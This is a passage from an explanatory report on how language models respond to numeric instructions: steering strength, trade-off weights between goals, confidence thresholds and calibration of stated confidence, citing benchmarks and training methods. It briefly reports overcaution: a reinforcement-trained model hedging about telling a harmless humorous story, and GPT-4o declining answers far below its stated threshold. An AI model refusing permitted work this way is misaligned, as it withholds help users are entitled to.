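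In practice, it has been less reliable than prompting. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on the SteerEval benchmark, using Gemma 2 9B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The benchmark's three levels differ in detail, not intensity. A level 1 target might be high enthusiasm, level 2 would add a way to express it, such as celebratory emphasis, and level 3 would require the word "hooray". A judge model gave each answer 0 to 4 points each for showing the target quality, following the original instruction and fluency, and the researchers combined the three scores.

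With prompts, Gemma scored around 3 at every level of detail. One common steering method scored 2.76 at level 1 but only 0.07 at level 3. The strongest steering method fell from 2.94 to 1.72. It makes sense that a general push toward enthusiasm doesn't produce one particular word, which a prompt can name.

The more relevant result for intensity scales is that stronger steering generally increased the target quality, but past a certain point the answers became less fluent and stopped following the instruction. Steering strength therefore has a limited useful range, and the benchmark doesn't show whether equal changes in strength within that range produce equal changes in the quality.

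Zhou and colleagues' earlier comparison also found that prompting worked about as well as steering or better, although they had tuned both methods for each model. *RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested steering in October on more realistic tasks, including agent tasks. Existing steering methods often failed to produce the intended behavior consistently and could substantially reduce task performance.

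### Larger and newer models

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of numeric style levels on GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or their competitors. Labroo and colleagues note that models larger than theirs may behave differently, but it is hard to predict how from the existing evidence.

Model size has had mixed effects. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, Llama 2 70B had a higher error than the 7B model for anger (1.50 versus 0.63) but a lower one for understandability (0.70 versus 1.55). In tests by Labroo and colleagues, Llama did far worse than Gemma although the two are almost the same size, so training probably matters more than a small difference in parameters. Larger models seem to get the order right more reliably than the smallest ones, and Gemma and Qwen already have little room to improve on single qualities other than clarity.

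It is harder to predict whether a model will space the levels evenly. The closest evidence is the experiment with five difficulty levels described at the start. GPT-5 mini and two other models tended to exaggerate the differences between levels, while Qwen3-8B compressed them. A user who learned to ask Qwen3-8B for a 7 to get a 5 could therefore overshoot badly after switching to another model.

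## Weights between competing goals

An instruction like "formality 7 out of 10" requests an amount of one quality. A weight doesn't request an amount of anything. When someone choosing a car weighs safety at 0.8 and price at 0.2, the numbers set an exchange rate, in which one more point for safety makes up for four fewer points for price. A model follows these weights if it picks the car with the highest total:

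total = 0.8 × safety score + 0.2 × price score

Suppose safety has a weight of 0.8 and price has a weight of 0.2. Both scores are out of 10, and cheaper cars get higher price scores. Car A has 9 for safety and 4 for price, and car B has 7 and 9. A wins by 8.0 to 7.4. If the price scores were out of 100 instead, making them 40 and 90, B would win by 23.6 to 15.2 with the same weights. A weight therefore has no definite meaning until someone fixes the scale for each goal. It also has no meaning alone, because only the ratio between the weights affects the choice.

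With the original scores, raising the weight on safety from 0.8 to 0.9 doesn't change the choice, because A already wins. The choice switches only once, when the weight on safety passes 0.71. So a model can follow the weights perfectly and still have a response curve that is flat almost everywhere.

### How an ideal optimizer would respond

Writing allows finer compromises than a choice between two cars. Suppose a model can write answers with many combinations of helpfulness (r1) and humor (r2). The best of these combinations form the *Pareto frontier*, where more of one goal always costs some of the other. Given weights of w and 1 − w, an ideal optimizer chooses the point on the frontier that maximizes this total:

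w × r1 + (1 − w) × r2

Which point that is depends on the frontier's shape. If it is a quarter circle, r1² + r2² = 1, a small gain in helpfulness costs r1/r2 times as much humor. The optimizer should keep trading humor for helpfulness until the gain and the cost, each multiplied by its weight, are equal. That happens when w = (1 − w) × r1/r2, which together with the equation of the circle gives:

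r1 = w / √(w² + (1 − w)²)

If the frontier is a straight line, r1 + r2 = 1, each added point of helpfulness reduces humor by one point. When w is above 0.5, every such exchange raises the total, so the optimum has no humor, and when w is below 0.5, it has no helpfulness.

| Weight on helpfulness | Helpfulness, quarter circle | Humor, quarter circle | Helpfulness, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
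| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.97 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.71 | anything from 0 to 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.97 | 0.24 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.11 | 1 |

On the quarter circle, raising the weight from 0.5 to 0.6 adds about 0.12 to helpfulness, but raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds only 0.02. On the straight line, the response jumps from one end to the other when the weight crosses 0.5. Both responses are correct, although they aren't proportional to the weight.

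When an ideal optimizer balances helpfulness against humor, raising the weight on helpfulness never makes its answer less helpful. A less helpful answer would have to make up for the loss with more humor, but humor now counts for less. If that trade wasn't worth making at the old weights, it can't be worth making at the new ones.

A fair test of whether a model follows weights should change only the weights and keep the tasks and the scoring for each goal the same. With three or more goals, it should also keep the ratios between the other weights fixed. It is then reasonable to require that raising a goal's weight does not lower the model's score on that goal. A stricter test needs an estimate of the frontier, meaning the best achievable trade-offs between the goals. Without that estimate, a researcher can't tell whether a score that stays flat as the weight rises is the model's failure or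 the correct answer.

Some people probably use weights to describe the finished mix, so that "80% helpful, 20% humorous" means scores in a ratio of 4 to 1. On the quarter circle, maximizing the weighted total already gives that ratio, with scores of 0.97 and 0.24. On the straight line, the requested mix would be 0.8 and 0.2, but the weighted total is highest at 1 and 0. Researchers have used both meanings.

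### Training models to accept weights

Developers usually build weights into a model with reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, a reward model for each goal (a separate network trained to score that one quality) scores them, and training makes responses with a high weighted total more likely. But this fixes the weights during training, so every new set of weights requires training another model.

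Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Rewards-in-Context*, trained one model to cover all the weights. They scored the responses in an existing dataset with reward models, wrote each response's scores into its prompt, and trained Llama 2 7B to produce the response from that prompt. Few responses in the dataset were near the frontier, so the researchers had the trained model write new ones from prompts that requested high scores, kept the better results, and trained on those too.

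The number in the prompt is thus a requested score, and a formula outside the model converts the user's weights into scores. In the main experiments with two goals, the formula set the requested score to the maximum for any goal with a weight of at least 0.5. For the other goal, it doubled the weight and set the score that far up the range, so weights of 0.8 and 0.2 became the top score for one goal and a score 40% of the way up the range for the other. A formula that matches the quarter-circle solution worked about equally well. Turning a weight of 0.8 into a score 80% of the way up the range worked worse, probably because this method sets the requested scores too low. With equal weights, it sets both scores halfway up the range, even if the model could reach 71% of the way up on both.

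The goals came in pairs, such as harmlessness and helpfulness, or humor and helpfulness. On both pairs, the method achieved better trade-offs between the two goals than separately trained models, with about a tenth of the computing time.

In April 2026, He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model for All*, introduced a method called Multi-Objective Control (MOC), which puts the weights themselves in the prompt. They trained Llama 2 7B on eleven pairs of weights, from 0 and 1 to 1 and 0. For each prompt, the model saw a pair of weights and wrote a response, which the reward models scored. Training then pursued two aims:

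1. Raise the weighted total of the scores.
2. Keep the average scores, after rescaling, close to the weights themselves, with a penalty when the squared error exceeds 0.1.

The second aim is to match the mix given by the weights. At each step, the algorithm searches for a balance between the two aims that improves both.

He and colleagues measured order with Kendall's τ, which compares every pair of weights with the corresponding pair of outputs:

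τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

They also measured hypervolume, the size of the region of score combinations that a method's outputs match or beat. A larger hypervolume means a better and wider frontier.

| Goals | τ, MOC | τ, Rewards-in-Context | Hypervolume, MOC | Hypervolume, Rewards-in-Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humor and helpfulness | 1.00 | 0.78 | 14.2 | 6.7 |
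| Harmlessness and helpfulness | 1.00 | 0.91 | 10.2 | 9.3 |
| All three | 0.66 | 0.33 | 50.3 | 27.6 |

With two goals, MOC's response was perfectly monotonic. For Rewards-in-Context, a τ of 0.78 over eleven weights means that 6 of the 55 pairs were in the wrong order. These figures measure only whether the balance between the two scores changed in the right order, so the steps could still be very uneven. The lower figures for three goals are hard to interpret because the researchers compared each goal's score with its own weight while the ratio between the other two weights varied. Even an ideal optimizer might not reach 1 under those conditions.

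In one example, the weights changed the model's answer to the question of how to get close to a crocodile without it snapping. With full weight on helpfulness, the answer was to approach slowly or distract the crocodile with food. With full weight on humor, the answer was a really big hat. With equal weights, it was enchantments and leather armor.

Putting weights in the prompt and training on the weighted total wasn't enough to produce this control. When He and colleagues removed the penalty in a test with Qwen2.5 7B, τ fell from 0.96 to 0.56. With the penalty alone, τ was 0.02, and the scores were also poor.

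They also tried a small simulated task with a straight frontier. A fisherman has 200 turns to spend on fishing or gathering wood, and each turn succeeds half the time, so the fish and wood add up to about 100 however the turns are divided. Programs trained on a weighted total tended to collect mostly one or the other, while MOC stayed close to the requested mix. He and colleagues present this as a weakness of weighted totals. If a weight is an exchange rate, though, collecting only wood is the right response to any weight on wood above 0.5. MOC did better because the test treated the weights as the desired shares of fish and wood.

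### When a larger weight lowered the score

Training doesn't always behave like an ideal optimizer, even when the weights on competing goals aren't given in a prompt. Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to turn written descriptions of business processes into diagrams. Software scored each diagram from 0 to 1 on syntax (how well it followed the rules of the diagram language), pragmatic quality (how simple it was to read) and semantic quality (how closely it matched a reference diagram). The reward was a weighted total of the three scores, with a penalty for invalid diagrams.

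The researchers compared equal weights with weights of 3:1:1 in favor of each quality in turn. These are the average scores for the favored quality:

| Favored quality | Llama 3.1 8B, equal | Llama 3.1 8B, favored | Qwen 2.5 14B, equal | Qwen 2.5 14B, favored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 0.926 | 0.662 | 0.888 | 0.881 |
| Pragmatic quality | 0.934 | 0.813 | 0.923 | 0.946 |
| Semantic quality | 0.594 | 0.564 | 0.567 | 0.548 |

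An ideal optimizer could never do worse on a quality because that quality received more weight. Llama did worse on every quality when it received more weight. Qwen improved only in pragmatic quality, and its small change in syntax wasn't statistically significant.

Rombach and colleagues suggest that the syntax-heavy reward gave the model too little to learn from. The method generates four diagrams for each description and learns from their relative scores. If the four have about equally good syntax, and syntax makes up most of the reward, their ranking is mostly noise. Llama ended up producing similar, poor diagrams regardless of the description.

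Other results in the study make it doubtful that the weights alone caused the drop. Llama's syntax scores were 0.869 and 0.926 with two versions of the equal-weight reward that were mathematically identical but programmed separately. Results can therefore vary between training runs, though this gap is much smaller than the drop to 0.662. When the researchers skipped an earlier stage of training on example diagrams, equal weights gave a syntax score of 0.664, almost the same as the 0.662 that syntax-heavy weights gave with that stage included. Without it, syntax-heavy weights gave 0.769, although only 26 of 105 diagrams were valid. Training can evidently get stuck at a low score with either set of weights.

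The weights appeared only in the reward formula, so this experiment can't show how a model reads a number. It does show that a goal with three times the weight of another won't necessarily get more attention, so developers have to measure the result.

### Applying weights while the model writes

Another approach leaves the model as it is and applies the weights each time it chooses a token. In May 2026, Luo, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *MATO*, described a method that works as follows:

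1. The model predicts the next token several times, with a different prompt each time. One prompt has no goals, one has each goal separately, and one has all the goals with their weights.
2. Software adjusts the weights in favor of goals that the text has served less well so far.
3. The software combines the predictions, raising each single-goal probability to the power of its adjusted weight.
4. A further calculation strengthens the combined preferences, and the model's next token comes from the result.

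Suppose the word "cereal" has a probability of 0.02 under the humor prompt and 0.001 under the helpfulness prompt. With an adjusted weight of 0.3 on humor, the combined value is 0.02^0.3 × 0.001^0.7, or about 0.0025. Raising the adjusted weight to 0.7 increases the combined value to about 0.0081, more than three times as much. The model doesn't have to understand what 0.7 means for this to work.

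The adjustment in step 2 makes the response harder to predict. It multiplies each weight by e^(−R), where R measures how well the text has served that goal so far, and then rescales the results to add up to 1. If R is one unit higher for the first goal than for the second, weights of 0.8 and 0.2 become about 0.6 and 0.4. This prevents the model from neglecting a goal, but it makes the user's weights only a starting point.

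Luo and colleagues tested six pairs of weights on helpfulness and humor, from 1 and 0 to 0 and 1 in steps of 0.2. Their method reached a clearly better frontier than the other training-free methods. The trained methods, including Rewards-in-Context on Qwen3-8B, moved more smoothly along the frontier but generally scored lower. They plotted the scores without giving a rank correlation, so it isn't clear whether the scores changed monotonically at every step.

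The smooth frontiers also hid some poor writing. When asked for a story about nuclear physics with a weight of 0.7 on humor, a model trained by reinforcement learning repeated that it wasn't sure it should tell one, while the decoding method produced a story about a Dr. Atom who tries to power the neighborhood with breakfast cereal. The untrained Qwen or Llama models can at least avoid the kind of damage that training did to the first model. Reward models can give a good score to text that no reader would call funny, so even a perfect τ shows only that the scores followed the weights. The same is true of MOC, because He and colleagues trained and tested it with the same kind of reward models.

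### Weights in an ordinary prompt

Most people who write "80% harmless, 20% helpful" are using a chat model without any of these methods. Luo and colleagues included such a case in their comparison. Their prompt assigned weights to helpfulness and humor, explained that a higher weight meant a higher priority, and told the model to trade off the goals in proportion to their weights.

The answers scored well, but their scores were poorly spread along the frontier, so changing the weights gave only limited control over the balance between goals. The researchers suggest that a model has trouble working out the relative importance of several goals from a single prompt. The two weights might also interfere with each other, as two intensity levels did in Labroo and colleagues' tests.

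A model that follows the weights can still produce badly spread scores, because even an ideal optimizer would produce only the two extremes if the trade-off frontier were straight. But the trained models reached a range of compromises between the same two goals, so the prompted models probably did respond too weakly or too unevenly to the weights. It is unclear whether their scores at least followed the order of the weights, because no rank correlation is reported.

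Harmlessness and helpfulness would be harder to test than humor and helpfulness. Almost any answer to a request for a soup recipe is harmless, so changing the weights from 80/20 to 20/80 should make little difference. The test needs requests where the goals conflict, such as a question about mixing cleaning products, where more detail could help one reader and endanger another. Even then, a chat model's safety training may determine the answer regardless of the weights.

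### The weights a model already has

A language model that compares options has some exchange rates between features before anyone gives it weights. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) estimates these rates from choices between hotel rooms that differ in price and in features such as floor and club access. The researchers fitted a statistical model with a coefficient for each attribute, then compared each feature's coefficient with the price coefficient to estimate the feature's value in money. The estimate for each additional floor was about 22 Hong Kong dollars for people and much less for all the language models. For another feature, the estimate was about twice the human figure for Gemini 3.1 Pro and four times the human figure for a 70-billion-parameter Llama.

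The same method could test instructed weights. A researcher would state the weights in the prompt, collect many choices, and check whether the exchange rates estimated from those choices match the stated weights. A single choice can't show this, since car A wins at both 0.8 and 0.9, but choices across many options with different trade-offs would reveal even a small change in the weights.

Results for judge models suggest that a prompt may not change these built-in weights as intended. *JudgeProfile* (2026) estimates how much each of 87 attributes, such as correctness or empathy, contributes to a judge's overall verdicts. When Qwen3.5-4B received a rubric with six attributes, its accuracy rose from 63.8% to 66.8%, but the match between its estimated weights and the target weights fell slightly, from 58.9 to 54.2 (100 is a perfect match). A rubric need not contain numbers, so this is only indirect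 evidence about numeric weights.

Using a formula to combine the judge's ratings of the same six attributes raised accuracy further, to 68.6%. Similarly, someone choosing a car could ask the model to score each car for safety and price, then calculate the weighted totals in a spreadsheet. The model's scores might still be wrong, but a weight of 0.8 would count for exactly four times as much as a weight of 0.2.

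## Confidence levels, obeyed and reported

The clinic's instruction to answer only if at least 75% sure sets a confidence threshold for the model to obey. If the clinic instead asks how sure the model is, and the model writes "75%", the model is reporting its verbalized confidence. The threshold is a control value, and its readout is whether the model answers or declines. The reported figure is part of the output, and the prompt sets no target for it. Researchers can check it by collecting many answers with the same figure and counting how many are correct.

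Obeying a confidence threshold and reporting confidence both require some internal signal of how likely an answer is to be right. To obey a threshold, the model must also compare that signal with the number in the prompt and act on the result. To report its confidence, it must convert the signal into a number. A model could do one of these and fail at the other.

### When answering pays

Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only raise the score. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding an instruction to each question to answer only if confidence is above a threshold *t*, because a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points.

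With this penalty, obeying the threshold gives the best score. If an answer has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score is:

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

Answering is worthwhile when p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t) is above 0. Multiplying by 1 − t turns this condition into p × (1 − t) > (1 − p) × t. Expanding both sides gives p − p × t > t − p × t, which simplifies to p > t.

For the clinic's threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, so the model should give it. An answer with a 70% chance loses 0.2 points on average, so the model should decline. (The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for this threshold, which must be a slip, because its own formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 would make answering worthwhile from 67%.) The table gives the expected score of an answer at three thresholds:

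| Chance of being right | Threshold 50% (penalty 1) | Threshold 75% (penalty 3) | Threshold 90% (penalty 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.2 | −0.6 | −3.0 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 0.2 | −1.0 |
| 95% | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

A model gets the best possible score at any stated confidence threshold *t* by answering when its confidence is above *t* and declining when it is below. Researchers can therefore change *t* and see whether the model's behavior changes to match, without asking it how confident it is.

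A later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, April 2026), reports such a test on four models from 2025: GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models answered 4,326 short factual questions from the SimpleQA benchmark, with stated thresholds of 0, 50, 75 and 90%. The prompts offered partial credit for declining instead of a penalty for errors. This creates the same incentive, because if declining earns 75% of a point, a guess is worthwhile only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

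All four models declined more often as the threshold rose, so they treated higher thresholds as stricter. But at 75% and 90%, all four had negative scores, which are worse than the score for declining every question. At the 75% threshold, a negative score means that the model gave fewer than three correct answers for each wrong one, so less than 75% of its answers were correct. At the 90% threshold, it means that less than 90% were correct. A model that judged its own chances accurately would easily exceed these percentages, because it would be nearly certain of many of its answers.

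The stated threshold still helped. With a penalty of 1 point per error, GPT-5 scored 0.05 when the prompt didn't mention the scoring and 0.18 when it did. Grok 4 rose from 0.02 to 0.22 and Claude Opus 4.5 from 0.07 to 0.14, while Gemini 3 Pro hardly changed, from 0.43 to 0.46. Scores rose further, to 0.30 for GPT-5, when each model answered twice and declined if it judged the two answers inconsistent. The models could therefore have avoided more errors than they did with the instruction alone.

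### GPT-4o at eleven thresholds

A score shows that a model misses the threshold, but not by how much. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) measured the size of the miss in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, into four-option multiple-choice questions and gave them to GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, a DeepSeek model with 671 billion parameters and a Qwen3 model with 80 billion.

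The experiment had four phases. In the first, the models had to pick an option. The researchers took the probability that each model gave to the option it chose, and rescaled these probabilities using a separate set of 1,000 questions to match accuracy as closely as possible. This gave them a confidence value for every question before the models were able to decline. In the second phase, the models could decline but had no threshold. The third was a steering experiment.

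In the fourth phase, the model was instructed to rate privately, from 0 to 100, how likely its answer was to be correct. If the rating was above a threshold T, the model should give its answer. Otherwise it should write "5", which stood for consulting an all-knowing model. T ran from 0 to 100 in steps of 10.

GPT-4o declined more often as T rose. To describe how its decisions depended on both the threshold and its confidence, the researchers fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. With a small term for the difficulty of the question left out, the fit for GPT-4o comes to this:

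tipping point = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6

The tipping point is the threshold at which the model declines half the time. An ideal model's tipping point would equal its confidence, so that it always answers at 80% confidence if the threshold is 79% and always declines if it is 81%. GPT-4o's tipping points were much lower:

| GPT-4o's confidence | Ideal tipping point | GPT-4o's tipping point |
|---|---|---|
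| 60% | 60% | 10% |
| 70% | 70% | 28% |
| 80% | 80% | 46% |
| 90% | 90% | 64% |
| 100% | 100% | 82% |

At 80% confidence, GPT-4o declined half the time when the threshold was only about 46%. Its chance of declining at that confidence also rose gradually with the threshold. According to the fitted curve, the chance is 18% at a threshold of 0, where it should never decline, 72% at a threshold of 75%, and 85% at a threshold of 100%.

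This response is monotonic, because a higher threshold always makes declining more likely. It is also off target, like that of the imaginary Model B, which wrote more words when asked for more but not the right number. As with Model B, a user could partly correct for this. By the formula, the clinic could get a cutoff near 75% confidence by writing a threshold of about 37% in the prompt. The cutoff would still be blurred, and the clinic could not move it to 50%, because the formula would require a negative threshold.

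Kumaran and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o treats errors as worse than unnecessary refusals. The prompt may have contributed, because consulting an all-knowing model sounds attractive and carries no penalty. This caution also improved accuracy only slightly, as each 10-point increase in the threshold raised the accuracy of the remaining answers by about 1.1%.

The 1.80 in GPT-4o's formula means that one extra point of confidence offsets 1.80 points of threshold. Ideally, it would offset 1 point. The value was 1.49 for Qwen, 1.05 for DeepSeek and 0.66 for Gemma, so a correction that works for GPT-4o would fail on Gemma. Similarly, a formality level learned on one model may not carry over to another.

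Gemma could treat the same threshold as irrelevant or as a quantity, depending on the wording of the prompt. With the prompt written for GPT-4o, it declined less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%, and the threshold had no statistically significant effect. The researchers then had Gemini 2.5 Pro write 20 paraphrases of the prompt. With 13 of them, Gemma declined more than 80% of the time at a threshold of 100%, and the main experiment used the one with which it always declined. That choice guaranteed a high rate of declining at 100%, but not the gradual rise at lower thresholds.

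### Does confidence drive the decision?

A language model might decline to answer because a question looks hard or concerns an obscure topic, without estimating its own chance of being right. Kumaran and colleagues compared several explanations by fitting statistical models to GPT-4o's decisions. A statistical model that used only the threshold scored 0.11 on a scale similar to R². Adding GPT-4o's confidence raised the score to 0.24, while the question's difficulty, its wording and the availability of relevant Wikipedia text added much less.

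This is still a correlation, so the researchers also changed confidence directly. They averaged Gemma 3 27B's hidden states on 25 high-confidence questions and on 25 low-confidence ones, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction. They then added this direction to the hidden states, or subtracted it from them, on 500 other questions, where Gemma could decline to answer but had no threshold to follow. Gemma declined about 28% of the time without steering, 66.5% with the strongest push toward low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest push toward high confidence. About two thirds of the effect came from probability shifting from the option to decline toward the four answers, and about a quarter came from a change in how Gemma acted on a given level of confidence.

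The experiment is good evidence that something along this direction controls whether Gemma declines to answer. It is a little less certain that this something is confidence. The researchers defined high confidence as a large gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of declining, so the direction may partly represent a preference for answering. They used only questions that Gemma had answered correctly, so the direction at least doesn't simply separate right answers from wrong ones.

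### Scoring a reported figure

If a model writes "80%" after an answer, that one answer isn't enough to judge whether the figure is right. Researchers use three measures over many answers, and each can give a good score even when the model's confidence figures are poor.

The first is *expected calibration error* (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into groups with similar stated confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps:

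ECE = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

The *Brier score* compares each figure with the outcome, where *c* is the stated confidence and *z* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = average of (c − z)²

Lower is better for both. *Discrimination* is the ability to give right answers higher figures than wrong ones. The usual measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher figure than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

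Suppose three models each answer 100 questions and get 70 right, but report their confidence differently:

| What the model reports | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% for every answer | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 90% for 50 answers (45 right), 50% for the other 50 (25 right) | 0 | 0.17 | 0.74 |
| 99% for every right answer, 95% for every wrong one | 0.29 | 0.27 | 1.00 |

The first model is perfectly calibrated, but its figure doesn't help anyone decide which answers to trust. The third is badly calibrated and has the worst Brier score of the three, yet a programmer who noticed the pattern could reject every answer below 97% and be left with only correct ones.

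In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) ran a larger simulation of the same problem. A predictor that always reported 50% had an ECE of 0.00 and an AUROC of 0.50. Another used only the difficulty of the question, not the answer, and had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83. So even good discrimination doesn't show that a confidence figure reflects the particular answer.

### A few high numbers

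Models tend to report the same few high confidence levels. For *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (September 2026), Wang, Luo and colleagues collected responses from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B to a large set of math questions, ten per question. Fewer than 5% of the responses had a stated confidence below 50%, and stated confidence was high for wrong answers too.

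Gemma 3 4B is a more extreme case. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, found that it reported near-maximum confidence for 97.7% of its answers to trivia questions, although only 57.2% were correct. Its reported confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.554, while a probe of its hidden states reached up to 0.837 on the same questions. Much of the information about whether an answer was right was in the model's hidden states but not in the confidence it reported. Similarly, the models tested by Yuchi and colleagues encoded which number was larger and still answered wrongly.

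Cacioli tried to fix this by training, and registered the plan in advance. Gemma answered each of 2,000 questions ten times, and the number of correct answers set the confidence figure it should learn, from 5% for none to 95% for ten. The plan kept only questions whose most common answer was right, so that Gemma wouldn't learn to give wrong answers. After training, AUROC fell to 0.509 and accuracy to 49.6%, which counted as a failure under the plan.

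The filter explains the failure. Gemma had got most questions either right all ten times or wrong all ten times. Removing the questions it always got wrong left a training set in which nearly every example had a confidence level of 95%, so Gemma had almost no examples of low confidence to learn from.

In an unplanned follow-up, Cacioli trained on all 2,000 questions, and AUROC rose to 0.774 on new questions. It stayed at 0.501 in a control that shuffled the confidence figures among the questions. But the trained model used almost only two of the scale's 101 points. Of 1,000 new answers, it gave 494 a confidence of 5% and 498 a confidence of 95%. About 22% of the first group and 77% of the second were correct. The two figures work as the labels "probably wrong" and "probably right", so filtering answers with a cutoff of 10% would give nearly the same result as a cutoff of 90%.

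### Changing the question or the answer

How someone asks for confidence could also affect the figure. Xia and colleagues tested ten methods of estimating confidence on eleven models, including GPT-4o and models from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families. One method was to ask the model how certain it was. Others used token probabilities, hidden states or a second model. The researchers reworded the prompt, compared differently worded answers with the same meaning, and compared answers with different meanings.

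Most methods gave similar confidence when only the wording of the prompt or the answer changed, but most of them also changed the confidence too little when the answer meant something else. If a model answers "1912" in one attempt and "1921" in another, at most one can be right, so the confidence should usually differ. The stability may come partly from the clustering of the figures, since a method that gives nearly every answer 95% would be stable under rewording but would also fail to distinguish between different answers.

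Changing the scale can have only a small effect, at least after training. In *ConfTuner*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained models to report confidence from 0 to 100%, then asked them for "high", "medium" or "low" instead. These words separated right answers from wrong ones only slightly less well than percentages did, and better than the words of models trained by other methods. This suggests that the training improved more than the models' use of particular digits. But a three-level scale is too coarse to show whether the models would treat 70% and 80% differently.

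### Training with a scoring rule

Li and colleagues trained the figure without telling the model what it should be. Earlier methods needed a target for each answer, such as the share of repeated attempts that were correct, which takes extra computing and can be noisy. ConfTuner needs only to know whether the answer was right, and works as follows:

1. The model answers a question and reaches the point where it has to write its confidence.
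2. Software reads the probability that the model gives to each of the 101 figures from 0 to 100.
3. It calculates the squared error that each figure would have, and averages these errors using the probabilities as weights.
4. Training adjusts the model to reduce this average.

As a formula, with q_i for the probability of writing the figure *i* and *z* for correctness:

loss = sum over i of q_i × (z − i/100)²

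Suppose the model would write "90" with probability 0.8 and "30" with probability 0.2. If its answer is wrong, the loss is 0.8 × 0.81 + 0.2 × 0.09, or about 0.67. If the answer is right, the loss is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.49, or about 0.11. Training on wrong answers therefore moves probability from 90 toward 30, and training on right answers moves it back.

If answers to a certain kind of question are correct with probability *p*, the expected loss from always writing a figure *c* is (p − c)² + p × (1 − p). The second term doesn't depend on *c*, so the loss is smallest when *c* is as close as possible to *p*. If two thirds of such answers are correct, the best figure is 67%. A measure is called a *proper scoring rule* if the only way to minimize the expected loss is to report the true probability. ECE isn't one, as the example of the model that always reports 70% showed.

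The researchers trained three models on HotpotQA, a set of questions that take several steps to answer, and tested them on it and on four other datasets. These are the calibration errors, with the four other datasets averaged:

| Model | HotpotQA, before | HotpotQA, after | Other datasets, before | Other datasets, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.480 | 0.041 | 0.226 | 0.125 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.677 | 0.103 | 0.380 | 0.210 |
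| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.631 | 0.421 | 0.315 | 0.254 |

After training, error fell greatly for Llama and Ministral on the kind of question used in training, and by nearly half on other kinds. Qwen's error fell much less, and on grade-school math it barely changed (from 0.131 to 0.130). Discrimination improved too. Asking Llama three times without this training and averaging its figures left the average error over all five datasets almost unchanged.

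A scoring rule determines which confidence figure is best to report, but the model still has to learn to report it. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, minus the squared error of the stated confidence. ECE fell, but AUROC did not rise. The model had shifted among a few frequently used figures until they matched its average accuracy, without learning to tell right answers from wrong ones. After training, its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of math problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

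The paper traces this to the model's *confidence prior*, which is how often it writes each figure before the training begins. Reinforcement learning works only on responses the model has tried, so it teaches little about a figure the model almost never writes. The researchers prove that the push toward or away from a figure can't exceed a limit proportional to its current probability. If a model writes "30%" once in a thousand answers, the limit is about a thousandth of the limit for a figure it always writes, so even a strong reward for writing 30% has little effect.

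Their remedy, CalibSFT, teaches the model to use the whole confidence range before reinforcement learning starts. The model answers each question 50 times, and each answer's target confidence is the average of the share of correct attempts and the answer's own score (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 10 of the 50 attempts are right, the share is 0.2, so a right answer gets a target of 0.6 and a wrong one gets 0.1. The training set has the same number of answers for each target, which avoids the problem that made Cacioli's first attempt fail. The model learns to state its confidence from all the answers but learns reasoning only from the correct ones. Across 16 benchmarks and five reinforcement learning methods, CalibSFT improved calibration and discrimination while accuracy stayed about the same.

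The limit also applies in principle to ConfTuner, since a figure with almost no probability contributes almost nothing to its loss. ConfTuner has the advantage of calculating the loss over all the figures, so the model doesn't have to write one first. Still, if Qwen gave most of its probability to a few figures before training, that could be one reason ConfTuner helped it so much less than Llama, though Li and colleagues' results don't show whether it was.

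### Ratings of interest and focus

Developers sometimes also ask a model to rate its own mood, for example as part of a welfare assessment. Researchers can check a model's confidence against whether its answers are right. They have no such outside check for a rating such as "interest: 7 out of 9", so they compare it with something inside the model.

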